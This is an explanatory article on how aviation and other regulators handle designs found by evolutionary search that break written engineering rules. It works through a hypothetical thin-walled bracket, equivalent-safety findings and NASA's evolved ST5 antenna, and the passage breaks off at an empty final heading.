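# Certifying designs found by evolutionary search that break engineering rules

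## Evolved designs, engineering rules and certification

In evolutionary search, a program generates many candidate designs, scores them, and makes new ones by varying and combining the best. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the applicable safety requirements. Certifiers rely heavily on written rules, most of which developed around designs that people drew by hand. A search program works from a score instead, so it can produce a design that outperforms the conventional one but departs from the field's codes, handbooks and working rules.

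Suppose an aircraft company wants a lighter aluminium bracket to hold a pump. Its present bracket weighs 400 g. A search program finds one that weighs 296 g and, in simulation, carries every load on the company's list with the stress below the permitted 250 megapascals (MPa). However, one wall is 1.8 mm thick, and the design code the company follows forbids walls thinner than 2.0 mm. Nobody gave the program that rule, and the code contains no reason for the limit. The company now has to find out whether it may fly the bracket and whom it has to convince.

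### One generation of an evolutionary search

The program describes each bracket by three numbers: the wall thickness, the height of a stiffening rib, and the diameter of a weight-saving hole. Engineers supply the fitness function, the score that the search is meant to raise. Here the score is 1,000, minus the mass in grams, minus 10 points for every MPa of peak stress above 250. All the figures are invented.

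| Candidate | Wall (mm) | Rib (mm) | Hole (mm) | Mass (g) | Peak stress (MPa) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (present bracket) | 3.0 | 10 | 20 | 400 | 180 | 600 |
| B | 2.4 | 14 | 20 | 344 | 230 | 656 |
| C | 2.0 | 8 | 30 | 252 | 310 | 148 |
| D | 2.6 | 12 | 30 | 340 | 240 | 660 |
| E (child of B and D) | 2.4 | 14 | 30 | 324 | 245 | 676 |
| F (altered copy of B) | 1.8 | 20 | 20 | 296 | 248 | 704 |

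Candidates A to D are the first population. Selection keeps B and D, which have the highest scores. C is the lightest of the four, but its stress is 60 MPa too high, which lowers its score by 600 points. Crossover then combines features of the survivors. E has the wall and rib of B and the hole of D. Mutation makes random changes. F began as a copy of B, and the program then thinned the wall and raised the rib. Both new brackets score higher than both survivors, so they join the population and the cycle starts again.

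F wins this round but breaks the 2.0 mm wall-thickness clause, which the program doesn't enforce because its fitness function has no term for wall thickness. The engineers could add the clause as a constraint, although nobody can state the reason for it. E would then win at 324 g, 28 g heavier than F.

Real searches use the same steps on a larger scale. In *Combinatorial and Parametric Gradient-Free Optimization for Cyber-Physical System Design*, Zheng, Betz and colleagues used evolutionary algorithms to choose the parts and settings of small drones, and scored the results in a flight simulator. With 19,200 evaluations per run, four variants of the algorithm reached 699 or 700 points, compared with 400 for random search, though none of these drones could follow a curved path. A two-stage search reached a best score of 1,489. Its first stage used a quicker stand-in score, computed for steady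 cruise, which was an unreliable predictor of the final score. Of three runs, the one with the middle stand-in score ended with zero on the flight tasks, while the other two passed 1,000.

Topology optimisation, a relative of evolutionary search that is more widely used in structural design, computes where in a given space material should go. Most versions use gradients. The program divides the space into small cells, calculates how slightly more or less material in each cell would change the score, and then adjusts all the cells at once to improve it. Kus and Bessa (2024), in *Gradient-free neural topology optimization*, report that this usually takes 10 to 100 evaluations, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for methods without gradients. Evolutionary methods also handle large numbers of variables poorly. According to *Wasserstein crossover for evolutionary algorithm-based topology optimization*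 (Kii, Yaji and colleagues, 2025), most applications use about a thousand variables or fewer, which makes the shapes coarse, and simple crossover between two such shapes often produces a part in disconnected pieces. However, on two of the structural problems in *A differentiable structural analysis framework for high-performance design optimization* (2024), a genetic algorithm (a common evolutionary method) converged much faster than the gradient method and ended close to the same result.

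Gradient methods need a score that changes smoothly with the design, but many quantities that matter for safety change abruptly. In a brittle part, a tiny change of shape can send a crack along a completely different path. Kus and Bessa optimised simulated parts for resistance to fracture with a gradient-free search, using a neural network to compress the description of each shape. Their results were about 30% better than those of a gradient method in every configuration they tried.

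A gradient method with no thickness term in its score would also have thinned the bracket's wall, so the conflict with engineering rules is common to all automated search. But a gradient method moves from the original design to the final one in small steps, as *A differentiable structural analysis framework for high-performance design optimization* points out, and an engineer can follow them. Crossover and mutation don't produce a sequence like this, which probably makes it harder to justify an evolved part for approval by comparing it with its predecessor.

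### Three layers of rule

How much trouble bracket F is in depends on the legal standing of the 2.0 mm clause.

A *binding requirement* is a safety rule with legal force. For example, under section 25.303 of the US rules for large aircraft, "a factor of safety of 1.5 must be applied" to the limit load, the highest load engineers expect in service (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). If the pump can pull on its bracket with 10 kilonewtons, the bracket must withstand 15. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code, still listed the section in July 2026.

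An *accepted means of compliance* is a code or standard that the authority recognises as one way to meet a binding requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes many of these as advisory circulars. In circular 25.571-1D, on fatigue and damage in aircraft structure, the FAA offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance and undertakes to consider other methods that an applicant presents. The wording of a clause can make an optional method seem mandatory. In an older circular on the same subject, the FAA explained that "shall" and "must" applied only to applicants who had chosen the method described there.

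A *design guideline* is a handbook or company rule that engineers follow by custom. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace one to an internal standard of the Douglas Aircraft company. For a part whose thickness may vary within its manufacturing tolerance, the analyst should assume either the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum (1.05 times for buckling), whichever is less. For a wall drawn as 2.0 mm, give or take 0.2 mm, the analyst checking for buckling would assume 1.89 mm. NASA later wrote the rule into the Space Shuttle specification, and a close copy applies to the Orion spacecraft. A rule can therefore change layer, here from company custom to programme requirement, while its content stays the same.

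When an evolved design breaks a rule, the consequences depend on what kind of rule it is. If the 2.0 mm clause is a company guideline, the company's own engineers can waive it. If it is part of an accepted means of compliance, bracket F breaks no law, but the company can't use that ready-made route to approval and must offer the authority another method with its own evidence. If it is a binding requirement, the company needs the authority to formally excuse the departure through one of a few legal routes.

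### Where rules come from and what they leave out

Some rules were written in response to accidents. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, credits much of aviation's safety record to investigating every accident and incident and using the lessons in later standards.

According to Zipay and colleagues, US designers in the 1920s used a nominal safety factor of 2.0 and load figures that varied by type of aeroplane. The Army Air Corps introduced a factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first for tail loads, and made it a general design requirement in 1934. Engineers had noticed that aeroplanes with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely, but no single calculation or test established the number.

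The thickness rule came instead from the need to simplify. The Shuttle orbiter had tens of thousands of structural parts, and analysts could not treat the thickness of each one separately. Rules then stay in use out of habit. Zipay and colleagues remark that many aerospace courses do not teach the factor of safety, so engineers learn it on the job from older colleagues and pick up their errors too.

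Rules appeal to certifiers because they are quick to check. An inspector can measure a wall in a minute, but getting direct evidence that a 1.8 mm wall will survive twenty years of vibration, damp and careless handling might take months of testing. The rule can stand in for that evidence because somebody once had grounds for thinking that parts which obey it are safe. Rushby says the committees that write standards build a generic safety argument for a whole class of systems, usually without writing the argument down. He thinks this suits passenger aircraft because they closely resemble one another and change in steps ten or twenty years apart.

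The FAA's *Certification of Transport Airplane Structure* (1999) reproduces section 25.307 as it then stood, which let applicants rely on structural calculation only for kinds of structure where experience had shown the method to be reliable. According to the circular, the intent of that requirement had not changed since the early 1940s. An evolved part may not belong to one of those kinds.

The harder problem is that a rule seldom states which hazard it guards against. The 2.0 mm clause might exist because thin walls buckle, because they corrode through, or because older milling machines tore them. If the reason was the milling machines, bracket F is fine, since newer machines don't tear thin walls. But if it was corrosion, which the simulation didn't model, F may fail in its eighth year.

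Even a deliberate attempt to record the reasons for a rule can leave some out. In its 1999 circular, the FAA added a paragraph headed "Intent of rule" to many of its structural requirements. The paragraph for the factor of safety gives the intent as a margin above the loads expected in service, but doesn't explain why the factor is 1.5 or what the margin is supposed to absorb. The FAA cancelled the circular in March 2017.

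Specialists disagree about what the safety factor covers. Zipay and colleagues say it covers only occasional loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analyst assumed. They say it does not cover mistakes in analysis, poor design, scatter in material strength or manufacturing faults, and they report meeting experienced engineers who believed it did. Muller and Schmid, two US Air Force engineers writing some decades earlier, held that the factor still covered "many contingencies".

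This disagreement matters more for an optimised part than for an ordinary one. The peak stress in the present bracket is 180 MPa out of a permitted 250, which leaves some margin for contingencies the safety factor was never meant to cover. Bracket F reaches 248 MPa, leaving a margin of only 2 MPa.

The same difficulty arises in software certification. DO-178B, long the standard guideline for aircraft software, requires engineers to write tests for the most critical programs from the requirements, and those tests must exercise the decision points in the code to a set degree. An applicant could propose a different method if it satisfied the rule's intent. Rushby finds three plausible intents: to make testing thorough, to force people to write detailed requirements (otherwise the tests would miss branches), and to expose code that no requirement calls for. A substitute that only tested thoroughly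 would look adequate but lose the other two benefits.

### What certification is

Rushby describes certification as assuring society that putting a system into use does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Someone outside the design team examines an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in all the circumstances it may encounter, including when its own parts fail.

Aircraft are examined by a public authority, which is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in most of Europe. The authority first consults the manufacturer and fixes the certification basis, the list of applicable regulations plus any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each item and produces the evidence. The FAA also approves certain company employees to do much of the detailed software checking on its behalf. The authority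 certifies a complete aircraft or engine, so the bracket in the example would pass or fail as part of an aeroplane.

Qualification testing is narrower than certification, which is a judgement about all the requirements that apply and normally draws on calculation, inspection and service experience as well as tests. In a qualification test, engineers load, shake, heat or cool a specimen of the design beyond what they expect in service, to show that it survives with a margin. A passed test is evidence about the conditions in the test plan. Space agencies rely on these tests a good deal, and an antenna that an evolutionary program designed for a NASA spacecraft went through them before it flew. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets the margins for structures.

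Approval in principle, which comes from the shipping and offshore industries, is given much earlier. A classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and checks vessels against them, states that a concept appears able to meet its rules. It does so before detailed design, when there may be no specimen to test. A developer can truthfully announce the approval before anyone is allowed to build or sail the vessel.

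### AI that designs a part and AI inside one

Bracket F is a piece of aluminium and contains no software. The search program finished its work before anyone cut metal, so the certifier has to judge the bracket itself. Most current work on certifying AI instead concerns trained programs that run aboard the aircraft and whose outputs affect the flight.

Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) distinguish the two in *AFE 87*, the report of an industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. Nearly all of the report deals with learning systems on board aircraft: how to manage the training data, how to test a network that has no detailed specification, and what to do when a small change in input produces a large change in output. They expected the first such systems in commercial aviation to stop learning before entering service, and recommended that any later retraining go back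 through certification.

In two paragraphs on machine learning as a design aid, they argue that the safety concerns are small because the algorithm only supplies fixed values for a conventional product, which engineers can check by accepted methods. Their example is tuning an autopilot's feedback loops. Engineers have standard measures of how close such a loop is to instability, and they can apply them to the finished controller regardless of how the settings were found.

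The reasoning also applies to evolutionary search as long as the product is conventional. It applies only partly to bracket F, because the accepted method of checking a bracket includes the clause that F breaks.

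## What the regulations ask of a design outside the rules

If the 2.0 mm clause is a binding requirement, the company needs the authority's formal agreement before bracket F can fly. Such a requirement is hypothetical, since the US rules for large aircraft set no minimum wall thickness for brackets, but the procedures for getting agreement are real. US aviation law has three ways of dealing with a design that the rules don't fit: a special condition, a finding of an equivalent level of safety, and an exemption.

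### Three routes in US aviation

A special condition is a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design, according to *What is a special condition?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 21.16 of the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the FAA prescribes one when its regulations lack adequate safety standards because an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature". The FAA includes enough new requirements to reach the level of safety that the general rules provide.

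Cranfield Aerospace planned to fit a Cessna 525 business jet with winglets and an active system that relieves the load on the wing. The FAA found that its regulations had no adequate standard for this and proposed special conditions to supply one. Special conditions sometimes become general rules. For years the FAA dealt with systems that affect structural loads on large aircraft one design at a time, until it added section 25.302 in 2024. Under that section, when such a system fails, the factor of safety that the structure needs depends on how probable the failure was.

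A special condition would not help bracket F, because the FAA already has rules for brackets and F breaks one of them. The evolutionary search doesn't count as a novel feature either, because section 21.16 concerns features of the aircraft, not how it was designed. A part with an internal lattice that no rule covers might well need a special condition, whether it was evolved or drawn by hand.

The second route, an equivalent level of safety, suits F better. Under section 21.21, the FAA can certify a design that breaks some airworthiness provisions if those provisions are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The provisions still apply to everyone else, and the company has to offer something that serves the same purpose.

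An exemption releases the applicant from the rule. Under Part 11 of the same regulations, a petition must name the section, explain why relief would benefit the public as a whole, and show either that safety would not suffer or that the design would provide at least as much safety as the rule does. The public-interest test is difficult for F, whose benefit is that it weighs 28 g less than bracket E, the best design that obeys the clause. The company would also need a safety argument much like the one for an equivalent-safety finding.

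### How an applicant proves strength

Even if the company were excused from the thickness clause, it would still have to prove that the bracket is strong enough. Section 25.305 requires a structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. For the pump bracket, the limit load is 10 kilonewtons (kN) and the ultimate load is 15 kN.

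Section 25.307 still accepts structural analysis alone only for structures where experience supports the method. An applicant must test any other structure, to loads "sufficient" to verify its behavior up to ultimate load. This wording dates from 2014. In its proposal, *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, the FAA said that sufficient testing could in some cases stop below ultimate load. The FAA's final rule of the same name brought the section into line with the European one.

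In the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular on this section, the amount of testing depends largely on how close a structure is to something already tested:

- *Derivative* structure has nearly the same details, geometry, load paths, materials and stress levels as structure on which engineers have validated their calculations. Analysis backed by the old tests may be enough.
- *Similar new* structure has comparable design concepts and materials. It typically needs some additional testing.
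- *New* structure differs significantly in design concept or material, or behaves in ways that existing analysis doesn't predict well. It typically needs new tests to both limit and ultimate load.

Bracket F can't be derivative, because its peak stress is 38% higher than the present bracket's. The company could argue for "similar new", since F keeps the present bracket's material, rib and hole, but it would have to justify that classification to the FAA. A topology-optimised part with branching struts would almost certainly be new structure. The circular's example of a change that may need no further tests is a heavier aircraft whose designers thickened some elements to carry the higher loads but kept the overall geometry. F, by contrast, has a thinner wall and a higher stress under the same load.

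The simulation that scored the bracket isn't enough on its own to certify it. The FAA considers computer models of complex aircraft structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. It also expects the applicant to investigate any mismatch between test and calculation, even if the specimen held the ultimate load. If F survives 15 kN but bends in a way the simulation didn't predict, the company still has to explain the difference.

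Applicants may also rely on tests alone. For a structure that carries flight loads along a single path, they must then increase the test load to allow for variation in the material. The FAA accepts an extra 15% for metals, which would raise the bracket's ultimate test load from 15 to 17.25 kN.

### Bracket F goes for an equivalent-safety finding

The company applies for a type certificate, the approval of a design, for a new large aeroplane. The regulations in force on the date of application, including the thickness clause, normally become part of the certification basis. The application is valid for five years.

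When the company reports that F doesn't comply, the two sides open an issue paper, the document in which the FAA records how it and an applicant negotiate and resolve a certification problem. An FAA order, *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers and Development of Equivalent Levels* (2014), sets the format and includes a template for the memorandum that records an equivalent-safety finding. A companion circular, *Issue Paper Process* (2014), gives applicants guidance on their part in the process.

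The company then has to propose its compensating factors. In published memorandums, the FAA usually names the regulation, describes the design features or methods that make up for the departure, and explains how they provide the level of safety that the regulation intended. That last item requires somebody to know what the clause was for. Here is what the company might offer under three different answers:

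| What the clause guards against | What could compensate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buckling | Supports closer together along the wall | Buckling calculation, checked by a load test |
| Corrosion | A protective coating and regular inspections | Exposure tests, records of similar parts in service |
| Tearing during machining | A milling process that doesn't tear thin walls | Process trials, inspection of finished parts |

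If the concern is buckling, the company can calculate how much closer together a thinner wall's supports must be. A flat wall buckles at a stress proportional to (*t*/*b*)², where *t* is its thickness and *b* is the distance between its supports. With supports 50 mm apart, *t*/*b* is 0.040 for a 2.0 mm wall and 0.036 for a 1.8 mm wall, so the thinner wall buckles at a stress 19% lower. Moving its supports to 45 mm apart brings the ratio back to 0.040, and the company can then show the FAA that the two walls buckle at the same stress.

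Corrosion needs a different calculation. If a pit deepens by 0.2 mm a year, it goes through a 2.0 mm wall in ten years and a 1.8 mm wall in nine. A coating that delays the pit by two years more than makes up for the lost year. The coating does not replace closer supports, which help prevent buckling but not pitting.

If nobody knows what the clause protects against, the process stalls here. The company can show that F carries 15 kN, but the clause might have nothing to do with strength under a single load. The company could list every plausible hazard and compensate for each one, but an FAA engineer would then have to decide whether the list was complete, which no test of the bracket can show.

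The history of the clause may help. US agencies have to publish a statement of the basis and purpose of most new rules, and the amendment notes printed under each section show where to find it. For older rules, the published record may not include the original reasons. Section 25.307 came from an earlier civil aviation code in 1964, and its published history describes the rewording only as technical clarification. An engineer looking for the original reasons would have to go back to the older code, and they may not be recorded there either.

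Unlike the 2.0 mm clause, some rules allow trade-offs, which make their purpose clear. Section 25.621, for example, sets casting factors, which are extra strength margins for cast metal parts, and permits a smaller factor when the manufacturer inspects and tests the castings more thoroughly. The factor is evidently there to cover hidden casting defects, so an applicant who wants a smaller margin knows what evidence to bring.

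If the FAA refuses, the company can appeal within the agency. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704* (OpenJurist), the statute that governs type certificates, a senior official must give a written decision with reasons. The applicant can then appeal to the head of the FAA, who may decline to hear the case. Courts cannot review decisions made in this process. FAA certification staff can use the same process to challenge a finding in the applicant's favour. Because the design would save only 28 g, the company would probably drop the argument and fly bracket E.

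### The European version

European law has close counterparts. Under Part 21, the certification annex to Regulation 748/2012, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets special conditions for novel or unusual features. It can also set them when the intended use is unconventional, or when experience with similar products has shown that unsafe conditions may develop. If an evolved part failed in service, EASA could use that last ground to impose conditions on others with similar features.

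EASA also accepts compensating factors that provide an equivalent level of safety. The binding essential requirements are in Regulation 2018/1139. They are much more general than CS-25, EASA's detailed standard for large aeroplanes, which is not itself law as the US part 25 is. EASA can allow a deviation from CS-25 when the applicant shows by other means that the design meets the essential requirements. EASA's test for relying on structural analysis is the same as the American one, so F would need much the same strength evidence.

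### Buildings, ships, railways and reactors

Other industries also have procedures for designs outside the written rules. The International Building Code, a model code that many US states and cities adopt into law, has a clause on alternative materials, designs and methods of construction (section 104.11 in the 2021 edition). SOLAS, the international convention on the safety of life at sea, permits alternative designs for fire safety under regulation 17 of chapter II-2 and has similar provisions for machinery and life-saving equipment. EU Regulation 402/2013 sets a common method for assessing the risk of significant changes to a railway. Under 10 CFR 50.55a(z), US reactor operators can propose alternatives to the engineering codes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made binding.

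| Regime | Who must prove the case | Evidence | What the design is measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, equivalent safety | Applicant for the certificate | Design data, test reports, calculations | Safety that the broken provision would have given |
| International Building Code | Person seeking approval | Research reports from approved sources; tests by an approved agency | Intent of the code, and the quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety of what it prescribes |
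| SOLAS fire safety | Owner, builder or designer who submits the design | Engineering analysis with hazards, assumptions and measurable criteria | Fire-safety objectives, and the safety achieved by the prescriptive rules |
| EU rail | Proposer of the change | Record of hazards, risk assessment, report by an independent assessor | A code of practice, a similar system, or an explicit estimate of risk |
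| US nuclear codes | Applicant or licensee | Written demonstration, submitted before use | An acceptable level of quality and safety, or the hardship test |

Every regime requires the applicant to prove that a departure from the rules is safe. The regimes differ more in what they compare the design with, and that comparison affects how much not knowing a rule's purpose hurts the applicant.

Suppose an evolved steel bracket will hold up part of a roof, and its wall is thinner than the building code prescribes. The building official must find that the bracket complies with the intent of the code, which is still difficult if the clause's purpose is unknown. The official must also compare it with the prescribed bracket on the properties in the table. These include durability, so somebody should ask about corrosion even if the reason for the clause, which was corrosion, has been forgotten. The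 official can require tests at the applicant's expense and must give written reasons for a refusal.

This difficulty is least likely to arise in fire safety regulation for ships. The main technical regulations in SOLAS chapter II-2 begin by stating a purpose, such as containing a fire in the space where it starts, and list the functions that the ship must perform to achieve it. A designer who wants to leave out a prescribed fire barrier therefore knows what the replacement has to do. The designer identifies the rules that the ship will break, works out the fire hazards, sets measurable criteria for safety at least equal to that of the prescriptive rules, and shows that the alternative meets them. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, evaluates the analysis. Any later change to the assumptions or operating restrictions behind it requires a new analysis and approval. This requirement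 would be useful for any optimised design, because a search program fits its result to the conditions it was given.

The rail method starts from the hazards of the actual system. For each hazard, the proposer of the change can justify accepting the risk on one or more of three grounds:

1. *A code of practice.* The code must be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the proposer must justify it to the independent assessor, and it must be relevant to the hazard. If the design departs from the code, the proposer must show at least the same level of safety.
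2. *A similar reference system.* The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval. It must also have similar functions, interfaces and operating and environmental conditions.
3. *An explicit estimate of risk.* The proposer estimates how often the hazard could lead to harm and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with legal or other accepted criteria.

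For a technical system whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the regulation as amended in 2015 sets a design target of no more than one failure in a billion operating hours (about 114,000 years). If the proposer demonstrates that rate, the risk does not have to be reduced further.

An evolved bracket on a train could be justified on the third ground, an estimate of risk, without anybody explaining the reason for an old thickness clause, provided that the clause belonged to a code of practice and not to a binding railway specification. The proposer would still have to identify the bracket's hazards. If the clause was meant to guard against corrosion and the proposer's engineers never thought of corrosion, the estimate would leave it out, and the bracket could still corrode and fail.

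Under the nuclear rule, an operator can show that its alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety. The rule doesn't use the word "equivalent", so it seems to leave room for an alternative less safe than the code requires, as long as the NRC is satisfied. The operator can instead show that complying would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating increase in quality and safety. A narrower US aviation rule, section 21.27, is similar. According to the eCFR, it lets the FAA relax a provision for a surplus military aircraft if strict compliance would be a severe burden and the alternative gives "substantially the same level of airworthiness".

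The NRC also has a separate rule on exemptions, 10 CFR 50.12. One of the special circumstances that can support an exemption is that applying the regulation would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it. To use this argument, an operator has to know why the regulation exists. An operator who could show that a thickness limit existed only because old machines tore thin metal would have a strong argument.

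### Whether anyone asks how the design was found

None of these procedures for alternatives requires the applicant to say how it arrived at the design. In US aviation, section 21.31 defines the type design as the drawings and specifications, the dimensions, materials and processes that determine the structure's strength, and a few other items such as airworthiness limitations. These processes are manufacturing processes, so a company has to say that it prints its bracket instead of milling it, but not that it used evolutionary search to find the shape.

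The origin of a design can still affect the evidence it needs. A search program does not inherently keep to structures like those engineers have already tested, and under section 25.307 a part needs more testing the less it resembles them. The same rule applies to an unusual part that a person drew.

Software and complex electronics are an exception, since their certification depends heavily on how engineers develop them. Redman and colleagues describe how the guidelines for both work from requirements. Engineers show that each part of the design relates to the implementation of a requirement, under DO-254 for electronic hardware and under DO-178C, the successor of DO-178B, for software. A search program may keep a component only because it raised the score, and then nobody can say which requirement it implements. An evolved circuit would therefore be harder to certify than an evolved bracket,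 even if it performed perfectly in tests.

Some regimes also regulate the organisation that does the design work. NRC quality rules require someone other than the original designer to verify safety-related designs by review, a different calculation or tests. EASA expects an approved design organisation to have its compliance evidence checked independently. If a program produced the design, the checker needs to be independent of the engineers who set up the search and chose its fitness function, because a mistake in either could affect every candidate.

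### Who signs

A person or company always takes legal responsibility for the submitted design. In the United States, section 21.20 requires the applicant to show compliance, tell the FAA how it did so, and certify in a statement that it has complied. Under the statute, as OpenJurist gives it, an applicant whose design breaks a rule must also certify that other factors compensate for any unmet standards and provide equivalent safety, "as agreed upon by the Administrator" of the FAA. So a company that used a search program can't pass this duty to the program's supplier. If it doesn't know what the thickness clause protected against, it has to decide whether it can honestly sign that certification.

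After certification, the certificate holder must still report certain failures and defects to the FAA, including significant defects in primary aircraft structure caused by fatigue, corrosion or lack of strength. The holder must report within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. If an evolved part cracked years later, the company would need to be able to investigate it, even though the engineers who ran the search may have left.

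The other regimes have different rules on who vouches for a design. For many buildings, state law requires a licensed architect or engineer to seal the drawings. On the railway, the proposer declares in writing, based partly on the independent assessor's report, that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level. A nuclear licensee must give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. In SOLAS cases, the flag state approves the engineering analysis, and the ship carries a copy of the approved documents.

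### The 2026 bill on novel aircraft

Congress has heard complaints that the rules don't fit new designs, though the designs were whole aircraft, not evolved parts. Electric aircraft that take off vertically mix features of aeroplanes and helicopters, so no existing set of standards fits them neatly. For such cases, section 21.17(b) lets the FAA assemble a certification basis from the parts of its existing rules that it finds appropriate, or from other criteria that give an equivalent level of safety. Manufacturers have found this process slow and hard to predict.

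At a House aviation subcommittee hearing on December 3, 2025, executives complained that the FAA had not identified certification standards for novel designs and components and that the process lacked transparency, according to the law firm Holland & Knight on the legal commentary site Mondaq. Representative Troy Nehls pointed out that nobody yet had a type-certificated aircraft of this kind.

The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act followed. Senator Peter Welch and five colleagues from both parties introduced the Senate version, S. 3885, on February 12, 2026. The House version is H.R. 7553. If it became law, the FAA would have to:

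- set out publicly how it intends to make issue papers work better, and specify when a manufacturer must submit one;
- give expected time ranges for the main steps of certification;
- issue guidance on delegating certification work for these aircraft.

The Senate Commerce Committee passed an amended version of the bill on July 22, 2026, with three recorded votes against. Mondaq reported after the vote that the bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate and that the House version was still in committee.

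The main provisions deal with timing and clarity. They apply to advanced air mobility aircraft, the category that includes these electric designs, so they would not cover an evolved bracket on a conventional airliner. If the FAA improved issue papers generally, the company with bracket F might learn sooner what evidence the agency wanted, but it would still have to establish the purpose of the 2.0 mm clause.

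## Physical designs found by search that were approved

A precedent would help the company with bracket F, but nobody appears to have documented an evolved design that broke a binding requirement and still won full certification. The nearest cases are an antenna that flew on three NASA satellites in 2006 and a floating wind turbine foundation that a Chinese classification society approved in principle in 2026. Automated search produced both, and people outside the design team reviewed them, but neither broke a safety rule.

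### The antenna for Space Technology 5

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission to try out new equipment on three satellites of about 25 kg each. Each satellite carried two small antennas, one on top and one underneath, to communicate with a dish on the ground. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) list the main requirements:

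| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis, all the way round |
| Standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 at the transmit frequency and below 1.5 at the receive frequency |
| Size | Less than 15.24 cm in height and in diameter |
| Mass | Less than 165 g |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. A gain of 0 dBic equals that of an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. The standing wave ratio shows how much of the signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. A ratio of 1 means nothing bounces back, 1.2 means about 0.8% of the power does, and 1.5 means 4%.

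These requirements limit the antenna's performance, size and mass but don't prescribe its shape, so a very strange antenna could meet all of them. Bracket F, by contrast, fails its clause no matter how well it carries the load.

### Two evolutionary algorithms

Lohn and colleagues ran two evolutionary algorithms that each designed a single wire arm. The program then made three copies of the arm at 90° intervals to complete the antenna.

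In the first algorithm, each candidate was a small program for bending and joining wire. One command added a piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and others changed the direction of the next piece. The commands formed a tree, so an arm could branch. The population was 200 candidates.

The fitness function, which the search was meant to minimise, multiplied three terms. One covered the standing wave ratio, another added up every shortfall in gain below 0.5 dBic, and the third penalised each direction in which the gain fell below about zero. The requirement was 0 dBic, so the target of 0.5 left some room for errors in the simulation.

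The engineers used the standing-wave term to push the search past the required limit of 1.2. At the transmit frequency, any ratio *v* above 1.15 counted as *v* + 2(*v* − 1.15), so an antenna at the limit counted as 1.3. The program gave no further credit for ratios below 1.1, so an antenna could not improve its score by sacrificing gain for an even lower ratio.

The second algorithm didn't allow branches. It described an arm by the coordinates of its bends, so an arm of four segments took 12 numbers. The population size was 50. The fitness function left out the standing wave ratio and penalised gain below 3 dBic.

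The branching algorithm also allowed for imperfect workmanship by simulating each antenna several times, with small random errors in the joint angles and wire thickness, and keeping the worst score. The same precaution would have changed the outcome for the pump bracket if small manufacturing errors could raise the peak stress by 6 MPa in either of the two best candidates. F would reach 254 MPa and lose 40 points, leaving 664. E, the bracket that obeys the thickness clause, would reach 251 MPa and lose 10 points, leaving 666, so it would win even without the clause in the search.

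### The hand-made antenna missed a requirement

NASA had also hired a contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, to design the antennas by conventional methods. The laboratory's engineers chose a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound into a spiral, but it did not strictly meet the gain requirement.

The mission managers accepted the conventional antenna even though it, unlike the evolved one, departed from a written requirement. Besides that requirement, they had issued a "desired" pattern with higher gain at low angles above the satellite's deck (2 dBic at 80° from the axis and 4 dBic at 90°). The contractor had aimed for that pattern, and the managers excused the departure because they were content with the result. No law was involved, and the managers knew why they had set the requirement.

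In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden of the evolutionary team wrote that the contractor's antenna had not met the mission requirements and that theirs had. They did not mention that the managers had accepted the contractor's helix.

Lohn and colleagues call the evolved antenna "100% compliant" and cite measurements in a radio test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, but the standing wave ratios they measured were slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once they corrected it. That explanation may well be right, but their claim that the antenna met this requirement rested on a prediction.

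### A new orbit during qualification

The first evolved antenna was already in flight-qualification testing when NASA changed the mission. ST5 was supposed to share a large rocket with another payload, but no such launch became available. NASA approved a new plan in March 2004, two years after the project's critical design review, according to *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004). The satellites would now launch on their own small Pegasus rocket and fly in an orbit between 300 and 4,500 km high, instead of one reaching about 35,000 km.

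For the lower orbit, the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, between 0° and 40° from its axis. The first evolved antenna had met all its original requirements but couldn't meet this one. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that four identical arms spaced evenly around an axis leave a dead spot straight ahead. The earlier fitness function didn't cover those angles because the original orbit didn't need them.

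The engineers switched to an antenna with a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been difficult to make precisely enough. Because the satellite spins, they also added a term to the fitness function that rewarded even gain all the way round. Within a month they had designed and built a new prototype, and tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the revised requirements.

The search produced the redesign quickly, but that speed didn't shorten qualification, because the new antenna had a different shape and the earlier tests could not qualify it. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the work, records that the agency approved one of the new designs and that engineers built and installed flight-qualified versions. It gives no vibration levels or temperatures, so readers can't judge from it how large a margin the antenna had.

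### What NASA's approval covered

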